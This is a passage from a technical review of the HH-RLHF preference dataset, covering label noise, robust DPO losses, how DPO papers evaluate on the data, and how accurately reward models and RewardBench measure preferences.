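Standard optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the total and leaves out the part that fits worst. It then updates the reward model on the matches and repeats both steps. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels.

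The SelectiveRM paper tested its method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, chosen because Cleanlab flagged few of their labels. After some labels were deliberately flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of the reward model's predictions from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reported noise settings use separate flip rates for good and bad labels, so it is unclear how well the tests represent noise that varies with the prompt.

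They did not train on HH-RLHF. Their only figure for it is Cleanlab's 38.97%, which doesn't measure wrong preference labels, and setting κ from that figure would leave out nearly two fifths of the data. The method also relies on similar texts having similar labels. In HH-RLHF, both replies in a pair follow the same prompt but have opposite labels, so a user would need to change the method to work on the difference between the two replies.

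### How much added noise lowers win rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels hurt performance by varying the noise rate in two tasks. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

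This pattern is roughly what the 1 / (1 − 2ε)² factor predicts. With 20% label noise, the data is as useful as a clean dataset 36% of its size, a loss that a large dataset can tolerate. At 40% noise, that figure falls to 4%. The factor also helps to explain why researchers can train useful models on HH-RLHF without correcting its labels.

Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did about the same harm when they occurred at the same rate. They may still differ in how easy they are to correct, because using a robust loss requires knowing how often the labels are wrong for the pairs being corrected.

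### When the flip rate varies

The labels in HH-RLHF are less reliable in some subsets, tranches and pairs than in others, so a constant ε is wrong for most of the data, even if it is right on average.

Solving the noise formula for the true preference gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the preference that robust DPO tries to recover. Suppose careful raters prefer one reply 95% of the time in two groups of pairs, but the flip rate is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. A user applies the average, 25%, to both:

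| True flip rate | Recorded preference | Preference after correction | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 122%, which is impossible | Grows without limit |
| 40% | 59% | 68% | 0.75 instead of 2.94 |

The correction makes the model overconfident about the cleaner group and leaves most of the shrinkage in the noisier one. If the noisier group is the harmless subset, the model will learn too little about safety relative to helpfulness.

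Ambiguous pairs create a different problem because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for disagreement. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer one reply and no one misclicks. The correct reward gap between the two replies is then 0.85. With ε = 0.25, robust DPO treats most of the disagreement as error, so it adjusts the 70% preference to 90% and trains toward a gap of 2.20.

A user should therefore set ε from the rate of clear errors (roughly 3% to 20%), not from the higher rate of disagreement. The training labels alone can't determine ε, because a 95% preference with a 25% flip rate produces the same label frequencies as a 72.5% preference with no flips. An audit of each folder could give a separate error rate for each, but it would still miss differences between pairs within a folder.

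### Synthetic flips on labels that are already wrong

Researchers who test robust losses often flip some of the labels in HH-RLHF and treat the original labels as clean. Zhang and colleagues call their starting point "0% flipped", although they estimate that 20% to 30% of the original preferences are noisy.

If a share a of the labels is already wrong and a researcher flips a random share s, the total share of wrong labels is

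a + s − 2as

The last term appears because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 20% of labels are wrong at the start, flipping 20% of all labels raises the total to 32%, and flipping 40% raises it to 44%. In the second case, ε = 0.4 is too low for a robust loss, and small errors in ε have a large effect at that level. Results plotted against "0%, 20% and 40% noise" were therefore obtained at higher noise levels than the axis shows.

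Random flips are also easier to find than most real errors. A flipped label on a clear pair contradicts thousands of similar pairs, so its loss stays high. Mistakes that most workers shared, such as a preference for dead links, don't stand out this way, so neither collaborative training nor optimal transport can remove them.

The results without added flips are therefore the best guide to how a method handles HH-RLHF's own errors. In those results from Zhang and colleagues' reward-model test, the conservative loss, the robust loss and ROPO beat the ordinary loss by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, close to the one-point margin of error for the full test set. The collaborative method's gain of 4.3 points is more convincing, but the test labels have the same faults as the training labels. A stronger test would have people check the labels on a few hundred test pairs and score every method on the pairs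 where those people agree.

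## Judging DPO results obtained on the dataset

Researchers who propose a new version of DPO often test it on HH-RLHF using the procedure from the original DPO paper. They fine-tune a model on the chosen replies, train it with the new loss, and count how often a judge prefers the model's replies to the chosen replies in the test set. Flaws in the data can affect every step of this procedure.

### The original dialogue experiment

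Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue. For dialogue they used HH-RLHF and tested only on conversations with a single human message. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune Pythia 2.8B, an open model with no chat training, on the chosen replies.
2. Train the result with DPO, using β = 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs.
3. Show GPT-4 each test message with the model's reply and the dataset's chosen reply, in random order, and ask which is more helpful.

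"Direct Preference Optimization" compares DPO with the fine-tuned model from step 1, with the original Pythia given two example conversations, and with a "best of 128" method. This last method draws 128 replies from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It is too slow for practical use.

The paper shows its win rates for dialogue only in a graph. It reports that DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen replies, and that it matched or beat best of 128 when each method used its best sampling temperature. The printed win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, are for the summarization task.

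The comparison between DPO and PPO was much weaker on HH-RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues tried a ready-made PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the original Pythia, so they used best of 128 as a rough proxy for PPO. The experiment therefore can't show that DPO beats a well-trained PPO model on this data.

The DPO paper also checked GPT-4 against human judges only on summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary but only 47% when it didn't, so the wording of the prompt decided which method won. GPT-4's prompt for judging dialogue didn't mention length.

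### Three ways the flaws enter

One test message that Rafailov and colleagues print is "what is 7 plus 2", and the chosen reply is "11". They don't print the rejected reply, but suppose it was "9" and the training data contained the same pair.

The first route is fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate "11" regardless of the alternative. If the original model gives "9" a probability of 50% and "11" 5%, and fine-tuning raises "11" to 10%, the wrong answer, "11", is still five times less likely than the right answer, "9".

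DPO provides the second route, because its loss favours the wrong answer, "11", over "9". With β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of "11" against "9" by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4, raising them from 1:5 to about 3:2. By then the loss on this pair has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.60, so training keeps raising the odds of "11".

The third route is the test, where a model that answers "9" should easily beat the wrong answer "11". Such a win is weak evidence of how good the model is.

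GPT-4 wrongly preferred the chosen reply, "11", calling it direct and accurate. The DPO model had answered "nine" but then described an invented "arithmetic-prefix method" at length. Bad chosen replies are usually easier for the model to beat, but if the judge misses the error, the model can lose when it should have won.

A single bad pair would rarely do this much damage, because a model has seen plenty of correct arithmetic elsewhere. Recurring faults, such as the evasive replies in the harmless subset, are the ones that matter. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* prints a reply that fits the first route. Asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean, a fine-tuned model apologises, says it doesn't have the information and invites another question. For the second route, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that label noise can bias what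 a model learns from the standard DPO loss.

The evidence for the low bar is the strongest. *Elephant in the Room* trained Alpaca-7B, a chatbot from 2023, with PPO and four different reward models, then compared its replies with the chosen replies in a cleaned test set:

| Reward model | People: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
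| Ziya-7B | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

Beaver-7B picked the better reply in only 46% of the pairs in that test set, slightly worse than guessing. Yet after Alpaca-7B was trained with PPO to score well on Beaver-7B, human judges preferred its replies to the chosen ones twice as often as they preferred the chosen ones. The comparison doesn't include Alpaca-7B before PPO, so much of the trained model's success may have nothing to do with preference training.

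An example in the DPO paper also shows how low the bar is. A user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, and the chosen reply expresses doubt that the assistant can write one. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's reply, which dates the movement from the 1950s to the 1980s and breaks off mid-sentence at the length limit.

### How later papers inherited the setup

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the DPO paper closely. It fine-tunes a Pythia model on the chosen replies, uses the result as the reference model for every method, and has GPT-4 compare the outputs with the chosen replies on single-turn prompts. It notes that Rafailov and colleagues tested only helpfulness, and it also tests harmlessness.

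*LSC-DPO* (2026) cites the DPO paper and β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β from batch to batch, as the sources of its protocol. It scores harmless-base and helpful-base separately. The judge is a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is outdated but makes the results easier to compare with those of older papers.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) has the judge choose the reply that is "more helpful and harmless", but the verdict line in its prompt still begins "More helpful:", as it did in 2023.

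*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, from March 2026, calls HH-RLHF "a standard benchmark for alignment research". It tests whether a small model can replace most of the human labels:

1. Train a small model on 30% of the human labels.
2. Have it label the other 70% of the pairs.
3. Fine-tune a larger model on the replies that the small model chose, for three passes.
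4. Train the larger model with DPO for five passes, giving more weight to labels about which the small model was confident.
5. Count how often a separate reward model scores the result above the fine-tuned model from step 3.

| Paper | Test prompts | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Single-turn | Chosen reply | GPT-4, on helpfulness |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization* | Single-turn | Chosen reply | GPT-4, on helpfulness and harmlessness |
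| *LSC-DPO* | Harmless-base and helpful-base, separately | Chosen reply | GPT-4 |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | Helpful, harmless and combined | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |

Comparing the DPO model with the fine-tuned model measures how much preference training adds. The first route also affects the result, because a fine-tuned model that has learned to apologise for not knowing about baby teeth is easy to beat.

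The scores can't be compared across models either. With human labels from the combined subsets, OPT-1.3B beat its fine-tuned version 71.5% of the time, while the much larger OPT-13B beat its own fine-tuned version only 56.9% of the time. A stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement, so, as the paper cautions, the smaller model's higher score doesn't mean that it writes better replies.

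The same problem may affect the comparison between methods. Models trained with human labels start from a model trained on replies that people chose, while the others start from one trained on replies that the small model chose. If each method is compared with its own starting model, a method can score higher just because its starting model was worse.

The new method raised OPT-13B from 56.9% to 61.3% and Qwen2.5-14B from 78.8% to 80.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run. For OPT-1.3B trained with human labels on the combined subsets, the paper reports 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. The two runs may have differed in their settings, but that seven-point gap is larger than the method's average gain of about five points over human labels.

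### What citing papers use the dataset for

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues to find out why each paper cited the work and how it used the data. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset mainly as a benchmark for optimising on human preferences, or cited it as background on learning from human feedback.

Chehbouni and colleagues searched papers for terms such as "trade-off", "balance", "tax" and "competing objectives", then checked how each paper described the idea. Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", as the downside of making a model safe. Based on this finding, they claim that later researchers treat the trade-off as a general rule.

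The survey covers influential papers rather than typical ones. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 1,000 citations of the original paper and took the 100 citing papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, a ranking based partly on citations, venue and date. They acknowledge that this method may have missed useful papers that were older or less cited. The survey also includes papers that cite the work without using the data, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the papers that train on HH-RLHF checked its labels.

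Still, the pattern helps explain how the protocol spread. Someone testing a new loss mainly needs a familiar dataset with published results to compare against, and can get a win rate without reading any of the replies.

### Whether method rankings hold on other data

The most direct test is the comparison by Yeh and Li, which covers six other losses besides DPO and robust DPO. IPO, for example, aims for a fixed gap between the two replies instead of widening it indefinitely. The average rewards for all eight methods, with "cleaned" meaning majority removal, were:

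| Method | HH-RLHF, original | HH-RLHF, cleaned | UltraFeedback, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.11 |
| IPO | 5.57 | 6.50 | 3.42 |
| SLiC | 5.48 | 6.77 | 3.70 |
| CPO | 5.31 | 6.20 | 3.48 |
| AOT | 4.88 | 6.19 | 3.72 |
| ORPO | 4.84 | 5.15 | 4.04 |
| KTO | 4.69 | 5.05 | 3.75 |
| Robust DPO | 4.24 | 5.39 | 3.66 |

Cleaning hardly changed the order. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Robust DPO moved the most, from eighth place to sixth.

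The ranking of the eight methods on HH-RLHF has almost no correlation with their ranking on UltraFeedback (−0.02). IPO falls from second on HH-RLHF to last on UltraFeedback, and ORPO rises from sixth to second. The correlations with the rankings on the original versions of PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 are 0.36 and 0.38. With only eight methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

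Label noise may not be the reason the methods rank differently on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies. Yeh and Li also give no error bars, and their shared settings may suit some methods better than others. The results do suggest that a ranking of methods on HH-RLHF applies mostly to that dataset.

HH-Golden allows a closer comparison because it keeps prompts from HH-RLHF but replaces the chosen replies with better ones. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains the same set of methods on both versions and gives every method identical data within each comparison. A method that leads on the original but falls behind on HH-Golden probably leads on the original because of how it handles bad chosen replies. However, if one model wrote the new replies in HH-Golden and another wrote the rejected ones, a method can do well by learning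 to tell the two models apart.

Differences between losses may be too small for most experiments to detect. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using 20 versions of DPO, five times each, and tested the results on school mathematics problems. Changing the loss made a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 10 for the general type of training and about 50 for model size. The rankings were also unstable, and in one comparison SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, rose from last place to second.

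Those figures are for mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, and may not carry over to dialogue. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar but broader conclusion, that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

The choice of judge and test prompts can affect results more than the choice of loss. *LSC-DPO* tested models released with the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, using the newer GPT-4.1 as judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the one that had only been fine-tuned, although preference training had seemed to help on two older benchmarks. These models were not trained on HH-RLHF, but papers that use the dataset rely on the same kind of judge.

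### When a shared noisy benchmark still works

The best defence of the dataset is that every method is compared on the same flawed data. A benchmark with many bad labels can still rank methods correctly if the flaws affect them all equally.

Suppose a share b of the chosen replies is so poor that any trained model beats them, and a method wins a share w of the other comparisons. Its reported win rate is then

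b + (1 − b)w

If 40% of the replies used for comparison are so bad that both methods always beat them, a method that would win 50% of the time against good replies scores 70%, and one that would win 60% scores 76%. Both methods look much stronger than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, but they are still ranked in the right order.

Random errors by the judge pull win rates towards 50%, just as random flips do to recorded preferences, but they preserve the order of the methods. If 25% of the verdicts are wrong, methods with true win rates of 50% and 60% score 50% and 55%. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many test prompts. Yeh and Li's results are consistent with this defence, since the order of the methods was stable before and after cleaning.

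The defence fails when the noise is uneven, as it would be if Pan and colleagues are right that noise varies with the prompt. Suppose half the prompts are simple, with a 5% error rate, and half are complex, with a 40% error rate. Method A is better on the complex prompts and method B on the simple ones:

| | True win rate, simple | True win rate, complex | True average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
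| Method A | 50% | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| Method B | 65% | 50% | 57.5% | 56.8% |

Method A is better overall, but the benchmark ranks it second because most of its advantage is on prompts where the verdicts are nearly random.

Wrong labels in the training data can also favour one method over another. A loss designed to tolerate them, or a method that discards or relabels pairs, should have an advantage over a loss that treats every label as correct. Such a method's lead on HH-RLHF may be real but disappear on a dataset with better labels. This matters if a paper claims a better general-purpose method, but not to someone who has to train on HH-RLHF.

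Some methods may benefit from the judge's biases. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A method that makes replies longer can therefore win without making them better, and adding test prompts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Prompts from the harmlessness data can also affect methods unevenly. A judge asked only which reply is more helpful may prefer a model that goes along with a harmful request over an evasive chosen reply. The comparison could therefore favour methods that make models more compliant over those that make them more careful. The judge doesn't always prefer compliance, though. When someone asked for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt fortune, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's refusal to a chosen reply about his family's wealth and ranch.

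### What to look for in a paper

- **Subset:** The paper should give separate results for helpful and harmless prompts, and say whether it tests single-turn prompts or whole conversations. An average can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.
- **Baseline:** A win rate against chosen replies needs the fine-tuned model's win rate beside it, since that model may already beat them. If the opponent is a fine-tuned model, every method should face the same one. The older methods should also get as much tuning as the new one. The most useful figure is a direct comparison between the new method and standard DPO.
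- **Judge:** Look for the exact model, the full prompt, a random order of replies, and a check against people on HH-RLHF itself. The treatment of ties also matters. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* reports 1 plus the difference between the shares of wins and losses, so a score of 1.2 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 20% wins and 80% ties.
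- **Length control:** The paper should report average reply lengths, or a win rate adjusted for length. *LSC-DPO* uses an adjusted rate as its main measure on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, because preference training can make replies longer, but describes only a plain win rate for HH-RLHF.
- **Repeated runs:** A margin of error calculated from the number of test prompts leaves out the variation between training runs. Several runs with different random seeds would reveal it, and a lead of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

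## Judging reward models trained or tested on the dataset

A reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF is the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. Competent models usually get between 65% and 75%, while recent ones reach 90% or more on other tests, and much of this gap comes from HH-RLHF's test labels.

### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose a reward model picks the better reply with probability a, and each test label is wrong with probability ε. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

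measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

At a label error rate of ε = 0.25, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, one with 94% scores 72%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε, or half the true gap in this case.

An accuracy of 70% on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about one percentage point, so its margin of error is about two points. If researchers tested the 90% and 94% models on different samples of that size, they could easily rank them in the wrong order. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of the 2,000 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points. To calculate this margin, a reader needs to know how often the models disagreed as well as their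 two accuracies.

Solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy behind a measured one:

a = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

| Share of wrong test labels | True accuracy if the model measures 70% | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |

Both labeling mistakes and ambiguous pairs limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. If 70% of careful raters would prefer one reply in a pair, even a perfect model matches a single rater's choice only 70% of the time. A measured accuracy of 70% could therefore come from a mediocre model or a perfect one.

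*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on reward model accuracy at 60% to 70% for older test sets such as Anthropic's, because annotators disagree. That is too low for HH-RLHF, where several models have scored higher. Two annotators agree with each other less often than a perfect model would agree with either of them, because both annotators make mistakes. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, which on one reading implies that the workers are right about 75.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match them on about 75.5% of pairs.

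The formula also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the workers' mistakes, but a model that has learned the workers' recurring mistakes scores higher wherever the test labels contain them too. On about 320 test pairs that Anthropic's researchers also labelled, Anthropic's reward models agreed more often with the workers than with the researchers. But Bai and colleagues found that the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, so training had probably averaged out some of the workers' errors.

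The same reward models reached 86% on the HHH evaluation, where people averaged 75%, which suggests that the models were better than their accuracy on HH-RLHF implies. Their three most confident mistakes on the HHH evaluation were all failures of honesty. In the worst, someone asked how US presidential elections work, and the models scored a fluent reply with several errors much higher than one that admitted not knowing.

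### Why accuracy falls on newer replies

Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three tranches, was 74% accurate on base test pairs, 70% on rejection-sampled pairs and 67% on online pairs. Bai and colleagues concluded that good replies are harder to tell apart. When they restricted a test to pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three possible reasons: judging sophisticated replies takes more ability, the training data contains few such replies, and two good replies tend to have similar scores.

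Less reliable labels would produce the same decline. If the model's true accuracy were 90% on every tranche, the three measured accuracies would correspond to label error rates of 20%, 25% and 29%. If the label error rate were 20% throughout, the model's true accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 78%. Measured accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. Both probably apply, since GPT-4 also disagreed with more of the workers' labels in the newer tranches.

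Comparisons between papers depend as much on the mix of tranches tested as on the model. A reward model could score seven points higher on base pairs alone than on online pairs alone.

### Common reward models on relabelled test pairs

*Elephant in the Room* tested ten models on its cleaned version of the test files, in which GPT-4 had chosen the better reply. Two of them were DPO-trained chatbots, used as reward models. Accuracy, in percent, was:

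| Model | Harmless base | Helpful base | Helpful rejection-sampled | Helpful online | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45 | 66 | 65 | 59 | 67 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 54 | 58 | 58 | 54 | 59 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 58 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 62 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74 | 71 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| Pythia-2.8B with DPO | 51 | 35 | 50 | 42 | 54 |
| LLaMA-7B with DPO | 57 | 40 | 61 | 54 | 68 |
| Beaver-7B | 62 | 25 | 62 | 66 | 46 |
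| Ziya-7B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Starling-7B | 76 | 80 | 69 | 65 | 78 |
| Starling-34B | 77 | 80 | 79 | 74 | 80 |

GPT-J's 45% accuracy on harmless pairs is further below chance than sampling error would explain. Anthropic's helpful-only models also scored below chance on harmless pairs, so GPT-J may have had little or no harmlessness training.

Some of the other low figures look like errors in the test. Accuracy on a mixed set can't exceed the highest accuracy on any of its parts, yet LLaMA-7B with DPO scores 68% on the mixed set and no more than 61% on any of the four files. GPT-4 labelled the mixed set separately, which could explain a small difference but not a gap of more than six points. The paper may have scored the DPO models differently on different files.

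Beaver-7B's results are just as odd: its accuracy is 25% on one helpful file and 62% and 66% on the other two. Reversing its scores on the first file would raise its accuracy there to 75%. When a model does far worse than guessing on one set and well on a similar one, a formatting mistake or a reversed sign is a more likely cause than a bad reward model.

There is better evidence that DPO-trained chatbots do badly on older test sets. On the four that Lambert and colleagues used, including Anthropic's helpful pairs, the leading purpose-built reward models averaged 71% to 75%, while the DPO-trained chatbots in their main results averaged 41% to 56%.

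### Reward models as judges

Many papers use a reward model to decide which of two chatbots is better. *Elephant in the Room* points to Song and colleagues' PRO paper, which used reward models both to guide training and to score the results.

The same formula shows the effect of an inaccurate judge. Suppose one of two chatbots gives the better reply on 60% of prompts. If the judge picks the better reply 66% of the time, as GPT-J did on helpful-base pairs, the measured win rate would be 53%. Distinguishing that from a tie takes about 900 prompts. With GPT-J's 45% accuracy on harmless pairs, the measured win rate would be 49%, and the worse chatbot would rank first.

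The formula assumes that the judge is as accurate on new replies as on the test pairs. The judge may do better than the formula suggests when one chatbot is much worse than the other, and worse if its mistakes follow a pattern, such as a preference for long replies. Results from such a judge are in doubt until people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

*Elephant in the Room* compared reward model scores with human ratings. Three postgraduates rated replies from the PPO-trained Alpaca-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and fluency. The paper then divided each test set into five parts and plotted the average human rating for each part against the average reward. GPT-J's scores matched the human ratings poorly, while Starling-34B's matched reasonably well. With only five points per test set, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance.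 Averages over hundreds of replies also can't show whether a reward model gives the better of two replies to the same prompt a higher score.

#### Training against a poor reward model

The choice of reward model also affected the chatbots. Of the four PPO-trained versions of Alpaca-7B, the two that people liked best were trained with Pythia-6.9B and Starling-7B, the most accurate of the four reward models. A higher average reward during training didn't mean a better chatbot, because each reward model has its own scale. The average was highest with Beaver-7B, which produced the worst chatbot, and lowest with Starling-7B.

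A reward model becomes a poor measure of a chatbot's quality once the chatbot has trained against it for long enough. Bai and colleagues split their base and rejection-sampled data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained chatbots against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

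If a paper uses the same reward model for training and evaluation, the evaluation will not reveal that model's mistakes. A second reward model reveals only the mistakes that the two don't share. Bai and colleagues warn that reward models trained on two halves of one dataset can fail in the same way.

#### Whether the test favours Starling

Starling learned from GPT-4's rankings, and GPT-4 also labelled the cleaned test pairs. Its 80% may therefore partly measure how well it imitates GPT-4.

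The overlap probably doesn't explain all of Starling-7B's lead. *Elephant in the Room* also lists results on RewardBench, which has human-verified labels. Starling-7B averaged 74.7% there, compared with 66.0% for Ziya-7B and 64.0% for Pythia-6.9B. These leads are slightly larger than those on the mixed GPT-4-labelled set.

Results on RewardBench's hard chat pairs are less favourable. Starling-34B chose the correct reply in 92% of the pairs from MT-Bench, where language models had rated the replies. It did so in only 31% of the pairs in which the wrong reply reads well but answers a slightly different question. Starling-7B averaged 45.8% on the hard chat pairs, slightly below Ziya-7B's 46.5%. Starling seems to favour polished text, as GPT-4-like judges do, and a model with that preference may also score well on much of HH-RLHF.

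The paper also used Starling-34B to score the four PPO-trained chatbots, one of which had been trained with the smaller Starling-7B. That chatbot didn't always score highest; on helpful prompts it averaged −7.5, while the one trained with Pythia-6.9B averaged −7.2.

A direct test would also score the models on the workers' original labels. GPT-4 reversed the labels on 24% of the helpful-base pairs the paper kept. If GPT-4 was right and the workers' errors were random, Starling-34B's ten-point lead over Ziya-7B should shrink to about five points on the original labels. A much smaller lead would suggest that GPT-4's labels favoured Starling.

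### What reward models learn from the data

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and comparisons from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on RewardBench.

The content of the preference data mattered more than the amount. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the starting model, PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best results on RewardBench's safety pairs at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback did best on chat, and HH-RLHF did best on reasoning, which is surprising for a dataset of everyday conversation. Depending on the model, training on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from training on all of it.

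One reason may be that the two replies in many HH-RLHF pairs differ little. Shen and colleagues measured their similarity and found far more near-matches than in UltraFeedback. They note that both replies came from models in the same family. Training only on the more dissimilar pairs often helped their smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones.

They also flipped 30% of the training labels and recorded how much of its peak accuracy each model kept:

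| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely tolerant of noise. Their percentages of peak accuracy make the damage from noise look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses still gets 50% right. If Llama 2 7B peaked at 70% accuracy on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%, and it would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

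When the researchers flipped some of the labels, the reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost the most accuracy with three of the four starting models. As they flipped more labels, predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS also moved towards 50% faster than predictions from models trained on the other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. That fits the other estimates, since extra flips do more harm to data that already has many wrong labels.

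Llama 2 7B Chat is the exception in the table. Shen and colleagues note that its RLHF training had already used part of HH-RLHF, so a reward model built on it may have learned some of these preferences before anyone flipped the labels. The ordinary and chat versions differ by 14 points on HH-RLHF and by less than 3 on UltraFeedback and LMSYS. Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions also differ by six points on PKU-SafeRLHF, which came out after Llama 2.

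Many other public chatbots may also have been trained on HH-RLHF. A researcher who builds on one of them should check its training data before treating the HH-RLHF test files as unseen.

### How RewardBench treated the Anthropic pairs

RewardBench has four main sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In March 2024 it also had a fifth, "prior sets", made up of older test data. That section included 6,192 helpful pairs from HH-RLHF and 221 items from the HHH evaluation, but left out HH-RLHF's harmless pairs. HH-RLHF's released helpful test files have 48 more pairs than RewardBench used, so Lambert and colleagues probably removed defective ones.

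RewardBench gave its "prior sets" section half the weight of each other section, citing noise and the lack of clearly defined tasks. The HH-RLHF pairs were one of four equally weighted parts of that section, so they made up about 2.8% of the total score. A ten-point improvement on them would raise a model's total by less than 0.3 points.

The prior sets as a whole could still change the ranking. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a DPO-trained model, scored 77.4 overall, below the 79.3 of RM-Mistral-7B, a purpose-built reward model. Without the prior sets, StableLM would have led 81.0 to 79.8. Some high scorers on these sets, such as UltraRM-13B, had trained on the matching training data, which may explain part of the difference between models.

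Later papers often leave out the prior sets, so their totals differ slightly from the original ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists what appears to be the same Llama 3 8B reward model twice, with identical scores in all four sections but totals of 83.6 and 84.7. The first total matches the original formula, which includes the prior sets, and the second is the plain average of the four sections. Readers can check which formula a paper used by averaging the section scores.

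A high score on RewardBench's prior sets is weak evidence that a reward model judges responses well. RM-Mistral-7B had the highest average on these sets (75.3%) among the top 20 models in RewardBench. But Ye and colleagues list its score at 34.9%, well below chance, on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a test designed to expose reliance on style.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark's material with harder tests and mostly new human prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on average. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists the subsets of *RewardBench 2* as factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties, none of which is a collection of older test sets.

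A high score on the first RewardBench doesn't guarantee a good chatbot, either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new version correlate strongly with later performance.

### Recent training mixtures
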